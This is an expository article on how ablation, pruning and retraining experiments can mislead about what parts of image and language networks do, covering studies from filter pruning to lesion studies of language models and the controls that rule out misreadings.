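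The original network recognised every zebra through A and ignored B and C. Accuracy returns because retraining teaches the network to use B and C, so the recovery doesn't show that A never mattered or that the drop only came from testing the network before it had adapted. The 50-point drop also doesn't show that zebras are unrecognisable without a filter like A. The two results come from networks with different weights, so neither corrects the other.

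An experimenter cannot test the stripe filter by training from scratch, because a filter has no role before training. If the layer is built with two filters instead of three, one of the two may well learn to detect stripes. Training from scratch suits parts that the designer can name in advance, such as a layer of capsules. To find out whether a network needs any filter like A, the experimenter has to penalize such filters throughout the network. A has a selectivity of 1. In the network trained under the penalty, the new filter outputs 6 for zebras and 5 for horses, a selectivity of 1/11, or about 0.09, and the next layer can still separate the two.

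Recovered accuracy also doesn't show how the network recovered. In the example, B and C already carried the stripe signal between them, but fine-tuning could also have restored accuracy by turning C into a new stripe detector. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter can freeze every weight up to and including the damaged layer and fine-tune only the later ones. If accuracy still returns, the damaged layer's remaining units already carried the information.

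In a fair comparison, the intact network gets the same extra training as the damaged one. Suppose the intact network scores 90% before that training and 92% after it, while the damaged network recovers to 90%. The damaged network then matches the original score but is 2 points below the equally trained intact network.

### Recovery after pruning

Most of the evidence on retraining comes from researchers who wanted smaller networks. In *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016) ranked the filters in each layer by the sum of their absolute weights and removed the lowest. They also deleted each removed filter's batch normalisation weights, so that it left no constant output behind. In a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, they could remove at least 60% of the filters from any one 512-filter layer without affecting accuracy. With retraining, they could remove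 almost 90%.

The two limits differ by roughly 150 filters per layer. The trained network used those filters, at least once the weaker ones had been removed, but the retrained network could do without them. An experimenter who measured only after retraining would count them as dispensable, along with the weaker ones. The figures may be unusually high, because these late layers work on maps of only 4 × 4 or 2 × 2 cells, which Li and colleagues suggest may have no meaningful spatial structure for a filter to detect.

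If fine-tuning can replace lost filters, it may matter little which filters the experimenter removes. Mittal, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Recovering from Random Pruning*, using a VGG-16 network trained on ImageNet that had 69% accuracy when intact. They worked backwards from the last convolutional layer, removing a fixed share of each layer's filters and fine-tuning briefly before moving on to the next, and then fine-tuned the whole network at the end. They compared choosing filters at random with six other methods. The table shows the accuracy for random choice and two of the six methods after they removed half the filters in every layer.

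| Filters kept | Fine-tuned on a tenth of the images | Fine-tuned on all the images |
|---|---|---|
| Largest weights | 59.3% | 67.6% |
| Random | 56.9% | 67.0% |
| Largest effect on the loss, estimated from gradients | 54.3% | 66.6% |

Of the three methods, the one in the bottom row comes closest to measuring what the network relies on, and it did slightly worse than choosing filters at random. The same happened in a test with 52 of the 1,000 classes. Mittal and colleagues kept the half of the filters whose gradients were largest on images of those classes, removed the rest, and fine-tuned the network on the 52 classes alone. Accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 82.0% when the filters were chosen at random. They give one figure per setting, so differences of a point or two may be luck, but choosing filters carefully clearly brought no large benefit.

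Mittal and colleagues attribute the recovery to the network's plasticity, by analogy with a brain recovering from an injury. The recovery doesn't show that filters were interchangeable beforehand, because a filter can have a specific job and still be easy to replace. When Bau and colleagues removed the 20 filters that mattered most for ski resorts, without any fine-tuning, the network could barely recognise ski resorts.

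Mittal and colleagues also measured accuracy straight after each removal, and found that random removal did no more damage than the other methods except in the first four layers. This is harder to reconcile with the ski-resort result. The difference is probably that most of their methods rank filters by rough signs of importance, such as large weights or frequent activity, whereas Bau and colleagues ranked filters by the measured effect of removing them. Damage to a few classes would also be hard to detect in the accuracy over all 1,000.

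### Different training, different recovery

Newer work on vision transformers suggests that the choice of which units to remove can have a lasting effect. *Variance-Based Pruning for Accelerating and Compressing Trained Networks* (2025) reports that its method still outperformed other pruning methods after 100 passes of fine-tuning, although the gap narrowed. A curve of accuracy against the amount of further training therefore shows a network's ability to recover better than a single number does. After enough training, the curve may reflect the training more than the remaining units.

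How much accuracy a network recovers also depends on the training signal. *STARFISH* (2026) compares standard fine-tuning, which corrects the network only when its output differs from the label, with a recovery method that targets the network's internal states. With the same images and number of passes, the new method restored more accuracy in every vision transformer tested, most clearly after the heaviest pruning. The method's own developers ran the comparison, but it still gives a reason to doubt that a failed recovery proves the remaining units cannot do the job, since a different kind of training might have succeeded.

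A network that regains its accuracy may still behave differently from the original. *Optimization over Trained (and Sparse) Neural Networks* (2025) uses pruned networks as quick stand-ins for the originals in a search for adversarial inputs, which are inputs altered so that a network misclassifies them. Fine-tuning the stand-ins helped after individual weights were pruned, but after structured pruning, which removes whole units, it made the adversarial inputs found with them less likely to work on the original. Fine-tuning after whole units are removed thus seems to change how the network reaches its answers, as it did when the zebra network switched from A to B − C.

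In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024), Lo, Cohen and Barez removed the neurons most strongly associated with a concept from language models, retrained the models, and tracked which neurons came to represent the concept. Performance returned quickly. The concept reappeared partly in earlier layers and partly in neurons that had already responded to related meanings, some of which then represented both the old concept and the new one. Tracking the neurons also identified the units that took over, which a recovered score alone cannot do. Lo and colleagues see a risk for AI safety, since removing the neurons for an undesirable concept may not remove it permanently if later training brings it back.

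### Capsules on a pruned backbone

In *Towards Efficient Capsule Networks*, Renzulli and Grangetto (2022) took convolutional networks that had already been trained and pruned, and replaced the last two layers with a layer of primary capsules and a layer of class capsules. In one version they froze the convolutional part, called the backbone, and trained only the capsule layers, while in the other they fine-tuned the whole network.

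The networks did poorly when the backbone was frozen, but with fine-tuning, a backbone with half its computation removed matched the full one on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 200 classes.

| Computation pruned from the backbone | Primary capsules | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 256 | 78% |
| 25% | 246 | 80% |
| 50% | 243 | 78% |
| 75% | 118 | 74% |

Renzulli and Grangetto attribute the difference between the frozen and fine-tuned versions to the features the backbone had learned. They say these features suited an ordinary classifier but not capsules, which are supposed to describe the position and orientation of objects, and that fine-tuning adapted them. If they are right, an unpruned backbone should also do poorly when frozen, and only the gap between pruned and unpruned frozen backbones would be damage from pruning. Accuracy did rise as they pruned less,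 so pruning probably had some effect too.

The table provides little evidence about whether the network needs its capsules. Each primary capsule takes eight of the backbone's output channels, and halving the computation removed only about 5% of those channels, so the number of capsules hardly changed. Pruning 75% of the computation halved the number of capsules and lowered accuracy by 4 points, but the much smaller backbone could also have caused that drop. All these networks were also fine-tuned, like the capsule networks of Sharifi and colleagues, so the figures don't measure how much a finished network relies on its capsules.

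### Training the small network from scratch

Pruning and fine-tuning produce a small network with inherited weights. To find out whether those weights help, researchers can train a network of the same shape from random weights. Li and colleagues did this and found that the new networks were less accurate than the pruned ones. They suggested that small networks are hard to train.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, repeated the comparison with the same shapes and got a different result. They trained the small network in two ways: for as many passes through the images as the large network, and for the same total computation, which allows more passes because a small network needs less computation for each one. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10.

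| Pruned shape | Li: inherited weights | Li: from scratch | Liu: inherited weights | Liu: from scratch, same passes | Liu: from scratch, same computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 93.40 | 93.12 | 93.41 | 93.62 | 93.78 |
| ResNet-56 | 93.06 | 91.31 | 92.67 | 92.54 | 93.05 |
| ResNet-110 | 93.30 | 92.94 | 92.69 | 92.89 | 93.60 |

The results differ most for ResNet-56 trained from scratch. Liu and colleagues' accuracy was more than a point higher than Li and colleagues', using the same number of training passes as for the large network. Liu and colleagues suspect that earlier researchers chose the training settings for their comparison networks less carefully, or gave them too little computation. Li and colleagues also reported the best test accuracy reached during retraining, which makes their figures for inherited weights slightly too high. Liu and colleagues averaged five runs,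 so their figures are more reliable.

Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with the other structured pruning methods they examined. They concluded that structured pruning is useful for finding the shape of the small network, meaning how many filters each layer has, and that the surviving weights typically help little. In many pruning methods, the researcher can set even the shape in advance, and then pruning a large network has no advantage over training the small one directly. The exception was a method that removes individual weights. Training from scratch could not match it on ImageNet.

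The good performance of a pruned network doesn't show that the surviving filters are essential, because a network of the same shape with none of those filters does as well after its own training. The surviving filters may have been essential to the original network, but only a test that removes them from that network could show this.

Later researchers have qualified the result. *A Framework for Neural Network Pruning Using Gibbs Distributions* (2020) reports that several newer methods, including its own, do better than training from scratch. These methods choose what to remove during training, so the remaining weights adapt to the removals as they happen. *Adaptive Structured Pruning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Time Series Classification* (Abdullayev, Devanne and colleagues, 2026) also prepares networks for pruning, in this case networks that classify time series such as sensor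 readings. It adds a penalty to the original training that pushes whole filters towards inactivity, then removes the filters whose output is below the layer's average on every training example, and retrains. It reports that this makes two designs 58% and 75% smaller on average while maintaining accuracy. Because the penalty favours inactive filters, these percentages do not show how many filters an ordinary network could lose.

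Two members of the 2018 team have since studied the same question in language models. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Small LLMs*, trained a model with 8 billion weights on 200 billion tokens of text, cut it to about half its size with several pruning methods, and retrained it on another 50 billion tokens. They compared each pruned model with new models of the same shape, some trained on only the 50 billion tokens and others on all 250 billion. The table gives average accuracy (%) over eight tests for four of the methods.

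| Pieces removed (method) | Pruned and retrained | From scratch, 50 billion | From scratch, 250 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layers (Minitron-depth) | 64.4 | 60.7 | 66.2 |
| Channels (Minitron-width) | 66.3 | 59.9 | 67.5 |
| Channels (FLAP) | 66.5 | 57.7 | 65.1 |
| Individual weights (Wanda) | 68.1 | 61.6 | 67.2 |

With only the 50 billion tokens, the new models were about 4 to 9 points worse than the pruned models, so inheriting weights helped. With all 250 billion, the new models overtook the pruned ones in the top two rows. The advantage of inherited weights shrank as Xu and colleagues pruned more, and it nearly vanished when they removed about 81%. They conclude that models pruned in small pieces keep knowledge that more text cannot fully replace, while new models can match those pruned in large pieces. The result in the FLAP row does not fully fit this conclusion, because FLAP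 removes channels and its pruned model still beat the new one.

These results are closer to the 2018 ones than they look. Liu and colleagues gave their new networks at least as many passes as the large network had received, which resembles the 250-billion comparison more than the 50-billion one. In both studies, new networks compare well with structurally pruned ones when they get enough training. A conclusion about whether a design needs some part therefore depends on how long the experimenter trained the version without it.

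### Comparing designs with and without capsules

A study of proteins shows how researchers argue for a component by training networks from scratch. In *Improving Protein Gamma-Turn Prediction Using Inception Capsule Networks*, Fang, Shang and Xu (2018) built a network to predict where a protein chain makes a tight turn called a gamma-turn. The network has blocks of convolutional filters, called inception blocks, followed by capsules. They scored it with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing.

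| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Full design | 0.4752 (±0.0111) |
| Without capsules | 0.4551 (±0.0059) |
| Ordinary convolution in place of capsules | 0.4485 (±0.0056) |
| Ordinary convolution in place of inception blocks | 0.4544 (±0.0106) |

Fang and colleagues call this an ablation study and conclude that the capsules are the most effective component. They report no significance test. If the ± values are standard deviations over five runs, as seems likely from their other experiments, the gap of 0.0201 between the full design and the one without capsules is about 3.6 standard errors, which would be too large to put down to chance alone. But replacing the inception blocks lowered the score by almost the same amount, 0.0208, so the evidence that both components help is much stronger than the evidence that one helps more than the other.

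The comparison may also favour the full design, because Fang and colleagues chose the amount of dropout and the length of the protein segment by testing networks with capsules, then used the same settings for the other designs. A network without capsules might have scored higher with settings chosen for it.

The difference of 0.02 only estimates how much the designers gain by including capsules. Even a perfectly fair comparison would not show what the capsules do in the finished network. Removing the primary capsules from that network one type at a time could show which types it relies on to recognise turns.

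### Training against class selectivity

The dispute over class-selective filters began with removal experiments, but these cannot settle whether networks need to develop such filters. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, point out that removal tests a unit in a network that was trained with the unit present. Performance may drop sharply only because later layers came to depend on the unit, or drop little only because other units are redundant with it.

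Leavitt and Morcos therefore controlled selectivity during training. They used the selectivity index described earlier, averaged it over the filters in each layer and then over the layers, and trained networks to minimise

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The table shows the results for ResNet18 on Tiny ImageNet, with 20 networks trained for each setting.

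| α | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.57% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.60% |
| −3 | 0.12 | No clear difference from α = 0 |

Lowering selectivity by more than a third raised accuracy by 2 points, and lowering it to a third of its usual level did not measurably reduce accuracy. Accuracy fell when selectivity was pushed below about 0.10. In ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, penalizing selectivity did not improve accuracy, but selectivity could fall by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and reducing it by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around 2%. Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, down to about 25% for ResNet18 at α = 5.

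These results show that classifying the images well requires far less selectivity than a network normally develops. They do not contradict the results of removing single filters. The Places network relied on its bed filter to recognise youth hostels, even if another network, trained under a penalty, could recognise them without one.

A network might satisfy the penalty without losing selectivity, by spreading it across several filters. In the zebra network, neither C nor a filter for *s* + *g* has a selectivity of 1, but their difference does. To check for this, Leavitt and Morcos compared networks using a measure unaffected by rotations and shifts of the outputs, and found that the penalty had done more than rotate or shift them. They also searched for the most selective combination of filters in each layer, and found that its selectivity fell as the penalty grew. So the penalty did suppress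 selectivity, at least in part.

The exception was the last two convolutional layers, where the most selective combination stayed about as selective as before. Removing units from late layers causes the clearest class-specific damage, and the penalised networks may still have had class-specific directions there that no longer lined up with single filters. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that networks can do without selective filters than that they can do without class-specific signals near the output.

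The title's claim of harm is also uncertain, because the penalty changes the whole course of training. It may have raised accuracy in some way other than by reducing selectivity, for instance by discouraging the network from memorising training images. The penalty would also do little to suppress a filter for stripes or wheels, because such a filter can respond to many classes and so have a low selectivity index.

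### Removing pixels and retraining

Researchers have also removed parts of a network's inputs and then retrained the network. Many methods are meant to show which pixels of an image a network relied on. One way to test such a method is to grey out the pixels it ranks highest and measure how far accuracy falls. But the network wasn't trained on images with grey patches, so the drop mixes the effect of losing information (deletion) with the effect of the patches themselves (spoofing). The same can also happen when filters are removed.

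Hooker, Erhan and colleagues introduced a benchmark called ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) to separate the effect of losing information from the effect of unfamiliar inputs. They replaced the pixels that each interpretability method ranked highest with a constant value in all the training and test images, then trained a new network on the altered images so that the grey patches were no longer unfamiliar. If the new network's accuracy was still low, the deleted pixels had held information that the rest of the image could not replace. By this test, many popular methods were no better than ranking pixels at random.

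The main objection is that retraining produces a different network. Suppose every photograph of a zebra shows both stripes and an upright mane, and no photograph of a horse shows either. The original network uses only the stripes. A correct method ranks the striped pixels highest, and ROAR deletes them. The new network learns to use the mane and scores 100%, so the pixels that the method ranked highest seem unimportant. Without retraining, deleting the stripes would have reduced accuracy to chance.

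The opposite error can occur when the two animals share no spare clue. If the method marks all of a zebra's stripes, the grey patch that replaces them has the outline of a zebra's body. A horse has no stripes, so the method marks something else, perhaps the head. The new network can then learn to tell the animals apart by the shape of the patch, and its accuracy stays high even though the deleted pixels held everything the original network had used. Training another network on the patch outlines alone would show how much of the accuracy could come from their shape.

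## Inferring specialised parts from selective drops

The large drop on youth hostels after removing the bed filter suggests that the network has a specialised part for recognising beds. Similarly, if a patient can no longer recognise faces after a brain injury but can still name objects, neuropsychologists may infer that the injured area is specialised for faces.

In a single dissociation, damage harms task A much more than task B. In a double dissociation, one injury harms A much more than B, and another does the reverse. From either pattern, researchers may infer separate modules, meaning groups of units that each do the work for one task and contribute little to any other. A double dissociation is better evidence for modules than a single one, but a network without modules can produce both.

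### How identical filters can seem specialised

Suppose a layer has ten filters, and each adds the same amount of evidence for the right answer, whatever the image shows. The network has to name birds in some photographs and cars in others. It needs at least one working filter to get the easiest tenth of the bird photographs right, two for the next tenth, and so on, up to all ten for the hardest tenth. It needs at least five for every car photograph.

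| Filters removed | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on cars |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Any three | 70% | 100% |
| Any six | 40% | 0% |

Removing three filters lowers accuracy on birds by 30 points and leaves accuracy on cars unchanged. This is a clear single dissociation, but removing any other three filters would have had the same effect. Accuracy on birds falls first because the network needs every filter to classify some bird photographs, but can classify every car photograph with five filters missing. This difference in difficulty isn't visible in the intact network, which scores 100% on both tasks.

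Removing six filters reverses the order, with cars losing 100 points and birds losing 60. An experimenter who removed three filters in one test and six others in another would therefore find a double dissociation, even though all the filters do the same job.

A double dissociation can also arise when both removals are the same size. Suppose the first filter adds 10 units of evidence for birds and 1 for cars, the second adds 9 and 2, and so on to the tenth, which adds 1 and 10. Removing the first three filters takes away 49% of the evidence for birds and 11% of the evidence for cars. Removing the last three reverses these percentages. Removing the middle four takes away 40% of each. The filters at the two ends differ greatly, but every filter contributes to both tasks, and no natural boundary separates a bird part from a car part.

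Researchers have seen this in real networks too. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1993 study of a small network built to model a reading disorder. Plaut and Shallice showed that graded damage could produce crossed deficits in this network, although it had no separate modules.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

Even a unit that only one task needs may not be specialised for that task. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a machine that engineers understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a processor nearly identical to the one in Atari's game console. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

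Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect, 1,560 stopped all three games, and the other 385 stopped one or two. If removing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, a researcher who knew nothing about processors might report finding a Donkey Kong transistor. Jonas and Kording call such a finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding two numbers, that any program might use. They doubt that the pattern would hold for other games.

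Testing so few games makes this mistake likely. Suppose a third of all games need a certain transistor. If an experimenter picks three games at random, there is a 44% chance that exactly one of them needs it, which would make the transistor seem specific to that game. With ten games, the chance is 9%.

The study shows that a transistor isn't necessarily for Donkey Kong just because Donkey Kong is the only game that stops without it. The causal finding still holds, since Donkey Kong really does fail when the transistor is removed. The study also doesn't rule out learning what a part does by removing it. Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more if they could have made the processor repeat a single mathematical operation, because the removals would then have shown which transistors that operation needs.

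The processor's designers built it to run any program, so no transistor is there to serve a particular game. Training, however, adjusts every weight in a neural network to improve performance on particular tasks. A network could therefore contain a filter specialised for faces, even though the processor has no transistor specialised for Donkey Kong, but the experimenter still has to show that such a filter exists.

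### Faces and objects

The best-known case for specialised parts in an image network comes from Dobs, Kanwisher and colleagues, who in 2022 trained convolutional networks to recognise both faces and objects. A later paper that used the same training sets, *Human-like face pareidolia emerges in deep neural networks*, describes such a network. It has the VGG-16 layout, which doesn't separate the two tasks, and a single output layer for 1,714 individual people and 423 kinds of object, or 2,137 categories in total.

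According to a summary from MIT, networks trained only on objects did poorly on faces, and vice versa. This suggests that the tasks call for different features, but a network that learned both could still mix those features throughout its layers. To test this, Dobs and colleagues ranked the filters by their contribution to each task and removed the highest-ranked ones. They concluded that the network had developed separate systems for faces and objects. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* adds that the early steps of face recognition used more general machinery, while the final stages relied on parts dedicated to faces. Ranadive and colleagues likewise found that class-selective filters matter most in the last part of a network.

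"We didn't build anything face-ish into our network," Kanwisher told MIT News. She and Dobs argue that a brain might likewise develop a face system without being born with one.

But the face task requires the network to tell 1,714 members of one category apart, while most of the object task is about telling different categories apart. The face system might therefore specialise in fine distinctions between similar things. A talk abstract on the website World Wide, apparently about the same project, reports that networks trained on objects together with food or cars also showed some segregation, but less than those trained on faces and objects. If the car task required the network to tell similar models apart, this result would count against the idea that any fine distinction produces a separate system.

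Many of the object photographs also contain faces, which may have made the two systems look less separate than they are. "Face" was not one of the object categories, but a network could use a face as a clue that the picture contains, say, a musical instrument. Removing face filters would then harm object recognition a little, even if those filters responded only to faces.

### Random damage to whole components

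Some researchers damage a random share of a large component and compare the effects on different tasks, rather than looking for the most important units. Hütten and colleagues did this in the detection transformers described earlier, scoring box placement and labelling separately. They set 5%, 15%, 30% or 50% of the weights in one kind of component to zero, using 100 random selections at each level.

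In DETR, the oldest of the three networks, the damage to the encoder's attention that lowered the box placement score by 39 points also lowered the labelling score by 29. Damage to the decoder's cross-attention, which brings in information from the encoder, lowered the box placement score by up to 26 points, while the labelling score stayed stable until half the weights were gone. Damage to the object queries, a set of learned starting points for the decoder, lowered the scores by at most 9 points for box placement and about 5 for labelling.

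Box placement declined more than labelling in all three cases, so these are single dissociations, and a difference in difficulty between the two tasks could explain them. Hütten and colleagues had expected box placement to be more sensitive because a slight shift in a box lowers its score, whereas a label stays correct until another label's output exceeds its own.

Comparing components is more informative than comparing tasks. Suppose an experimenter damages the encoder's attention just enough to lower box placement by 20 points, then separately damages the decoder's cross-attention enough to cause the same drop. If labelling falls further in the first case, the difference can't come merely from box placement being easier to disrupt, because box placement fell equally in both. Hütten and colleagues tested four levels of damage, so their curves would allow a rough version of this comparison.

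The way they measured labelling could weaken even that result. They matched predicted boxes to real objects and excluded unmatched predictions before calculating the label score. If damage causes the network to misplace the boxes of small or partly hidden objects, those objects may drop out of the score, and the remaining ones may be easier to label. This could hide a loss in labelling, and might also help explain why labelling improved in their newest network, DINO, when they damaged its cross-attention.

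To compare parts of language models, Roll and colleagues damaged five models with about a billion weights each. Each time, they chose one of seven kinds of weight matrix in one layer and set a random 25%, 50% or 75% of its weights, or all of them, to zero. Another language model then checked the damaged models' text for 21 symptoms of aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The researchers compared attention with feed-forward layers (the layers of neurons) only within the same model, at the same depth and with the same percentage of weights removed.

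Damage to attention and damage to feed-forward layers were about equally harmful, causing at least one symptom in 56.8% and 59.4% of responses respectively, but the mix of symptoms differed. Feed-forward damage led to more text that was vague, formulaic or off-topic, while attention damage affected fluency and the forms of words more. Roll and colleagues measured this difference as the Euclidean distance between the two sets of symptom rates, which was 3.73 percentage points, or 8.05 when they removed whole matrices.

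These differences are reliable but small. Spread evenly over 21 symptoms, a total of 3.73 would be only about 0.18 points per symptom. The differences show that the components contribute differently to the text, but they don't establish that one is a module for meaning and the other for fluency.

The severity of the damage probably doesn't explain the difference. Removing the same percentage of weights removes more of them from feed-forward matrices, which are usually several times larger than attention matrices. But the difference remained when Roll and colleagues compared cases with similar numbers of symptoms. They also got similar results when they replaced weights with their mean instead of zero, and when a different model scored the text.

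Random damage does not select units by their effect, so the selection cannot exaggerate the result. However, it also cannot find a small specialised part. If 1% of a component's weights served one task, removing a random half of the component would destroy about half of those weights and half of the rest.

### Choosing the most important units

To find smaller parts, researchers have to rank weights or units by some measure of importance. In *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this for three languages in six language models. They trained each model further on novels in English, Chinese or French, and scored each weight by multiplying its size by the sum of its gradients' absolute values. They defined the shared core as the 1% of weights with the highest total score across all three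 languages. For each language, they also selected the 1% of weights whose rank in that language most exceeded their rank in the other two.

They measured how well the models' internal states predicted brain scans of 112 people who had listened to *The Little Prince* in their native language, rather than the models' accuracy on a task. Removing the core reduced the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity by 60.32%.

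This seems to identify a part that serves all three languages, but the removal may have wrecked the models. In Qwen2.5-7B, it raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing evenly among all of Qwen's roughly 150,000 tokens would give a perplexity of about 150,000, so the damaged model did far worse than guessing. Its internal states might have been useless for predicting anything.

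As a control, Cui and colleagues also removed the same number of weights at random. The size of the disturbance was not matched, because their ranking, unlike random selection, favours large weights. They acknowledge that general damage may explain part of the result, and recommend removing different percentages of weights and comparing removals that harm language ability equally.

The single-language sets are better evidence, because they are equal in size and each can serve as a control for the other two. In Mistral-8B, removing a language's own set harmed predictions most for native speakers of that language. The separation was incomplete, since the English and French sets also affected speakers of each other's language more than they affected Chinese speakers. Because the English set came from *Jane Eyre* and *Pride and Prejudice*, some of its weights may be specific to the style of those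 novels rather than to English.

Han and colleagues ran a more demanding test by choosing neurons on one task and measuring the loss of accuracy on others. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In each of six language models, they selected the top 0.1% of neurons for one task, replaced their values with those from an altered question, and tested the model on every other task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 points on tasks from the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks from other domains.

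The table gives the average drops in points. A domain's neurons are those selected for its tasks, and the average for its own tasks excludes the task used to select the neurons.

| Domain | Its neurons, its own tasks | Its neurons, other domains' tasks | Other domains' neurons, its tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
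| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The first row shows a double dissociation between language and the other domains. Removing language neurons hurt performance on language tasks and almost nothing else, while removing other neurons barely affected language tasks. Social reasoning had a similar pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant in either direction.

Differences in difficulty between the domains probably do not explain the main result. The models' average scores in the four domains were close, between 81% and 85%. Equal scores do not guarantee equal sensitivity to damage, as the bird and car example shows. But if formal reasoning were fragile, its score should also have fallen substantially when Han and colleagues removed neurons chosen for other domains, and it fell by only 1.9 points.

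They report no comparison with random neurons. The other domains' neurons partly serve as a control, since they match in number and also ranked highly for some task. But they may not match in layer, because language neurons were also common in early layers, where reasoning neurons were rare.

Another possible explanation is that the tasks share a format. Han and colleagues ranked neurons by their activity just before the answer. All the arithmetic tasks require a number there, so some of their shared neurons might help to produce numbers rather than to calculate. In the physical domain, seven of the nine tasks use the same prompt format, with two worked examples. Three of the social tasks have a similar format. If removing neurons chosen for a physical task harmed those three more than the other social tasks, the shared format would explain some of the damage.

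Han and colleagues ruled out a simpler version of this objection. Tasks in the same domain often use similar words in their prompts, but this similarity did not fully explain how many neurons the tasks shared. The procedure also found little separation between the reasoning domains in GPT-2, which could do the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks, so the test questions alone were not enough to produce the pattern.

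### Controls for a selective drop

Each of these studies leaves open at least one explanation that a suitable control could exclude.

| Control | False conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| Random units matched for number, layer and activation strength | These units are special, when equal damage to others in the layer would do the same |
| Choosing units on some data and testing them on other data | These units serve task A, when they only happened to matter for the images used to find them |
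| Networks trained from several random starts | Training on A and B produces a part for A, when one network happened to develop it |
| Removing units in gradually increasing numbers | A and B have separate parts, when they use the same units but fail at different levels of damage |
| A second task of equal difficulty | These units are for A, when A is merely easier to disrupt |

When using random units as a control, the experimenter should compare the difference between the two drops, not only the drop on task A. Suppose removing the chosen filters lowers the score by 30 points on faces and 10 on objects, while removing matched random sets lowers it by 24 and 5 on average. The gap between the tasks is 20 points for the chosen filters and 19 for the random sets, so the chosen filters are more important in general but hardly more specialised for faces. The random sets are matched on activation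 strength because including too many nearly inactive filters would make the comparison too lenient.

The experimenter can use the same random removals to match the tasks for difficulty. Before testing the chosen filters, they can blur the images of one task, or change its number of classes, until random removals lower both scores by about the same amount. This is a better match than equal accuracy in the intact network, but it may work at only one level of damage. In the bird and car example, the balance between the tasks changes as more filters are removed.

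It therefore helps to remove units gradually. For each set, the experimenter can plot accuracy on birds against accuracy on cars as the damage increases. In the example, every set of filters produces the same curve, which passes through 70% on birds and 100% on cars, then through 40% on birds and 0% on cars. A single shared resource is enough to explain this curve. If removing one set mostly lowered accuracy on birds and removing another mostly lowered accuracy on cars, the curves would differ, and a single shared resource could not explain them. The curves would also differ for the filters with gradually changing contributions, so different curves can show that units differ without showing that the network has modules.

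Choosing units on separate data keeps chance from inflating the largest class drop. Han and colleagues use a different task, which is a stricter test because the neurons have to matter beyond the questions that identified them. But if the two tasks share an answer format, the neurons could still matter only because they help produce that format.

Hütten and colleagues drew 100 random sets of weights, and Roll and colleagues repeated some of their removals with other random selections. These repeats guard against an unlucky choice of weights, but they all use the same trained networks. For a claim about what training tends to produce, each trained network counts as one observation, however many images or filters the experimenter tests. If each of five networks were equally likely to favour either result, all five would match a prediction by chance only once in 32 times.

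The matching part can be in a different place in each network, because filter 17 in one has no connection with filter 17 in another. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the whole search in every network and compare the patterns of drops. Hütten and colleagues did something similar for one finding in DINO. Removing a set of learned inputs to the decoder raised the labelling score by 1.15 points in a public copy and by 2.19 in a copy they trained themselves, with almost no change in box placement in either. Han and colleagues found the same broad pattern in six models from four families, which differ in much more than their random starts.

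None of these controls excludes redundancy, so a small drop on task B may only mean that B has spare copies.

### Specialisation as a matter of degree

Researchers who report specialised parts can reply that critics are asking for too much. A part can be specialised for faces even if removing it slightly harms object recognition, just as a kitchen is specialised for cooking although people also eat and talk there. On this view, specialisation is a matter of degree, and an imperfect double dissociation can still be informative. The weaker segregation of food and cars fits this view, as does the range in Han and colleagues' results. Removing language neurons did 44 times as much damage within their domain as outside it, compared with about four times for physical and social reasoning neurons.

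Even in the clearest cases, how specialised a part seems depends on how much the experimenter includes in it. Han and colleagues repeated their removals in Qwen2.5-32B with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The table gives the average drops in points.

| Share of neurons replaced | Drop on tasks in the same domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 |
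| 0.1% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| 5% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 |

The highest-ranked neurons are the most specialised, and each increase in the size of the set adds less specialised ones. Damage to other domains rises at every step. If each domain had a sharply bounded module, that damage should stay near its lowest level until the set outgrew the module. The pattern looks more like that of the filters whose contributions change gradually from birds to cars, although averaging over domains with modules of different sizes could also smooth out a sharp boundary.

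The neurons chosen for different tasks also overlap less than the word "module" suggests. Based on the overlaps that Han and colleagues report, two tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons and two tasks in different domains share about 6%, compared with 0.1% for random sets of this size. Most of the top neurons for an arithmetic task are therefore not among the top neurons for a logic task.

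Treating specialisation as a matter of degree makes the claim more realistic but also easier to satisfy. Any two sets of units will differ at least slightly in how they affect two tasks, as the small differences between attention and feed-forward damage show. For the claim to be informative, a researcher has to report how much larger one drop is than the other, at what level of damage, and how that difference compares with the difference for matched random units.

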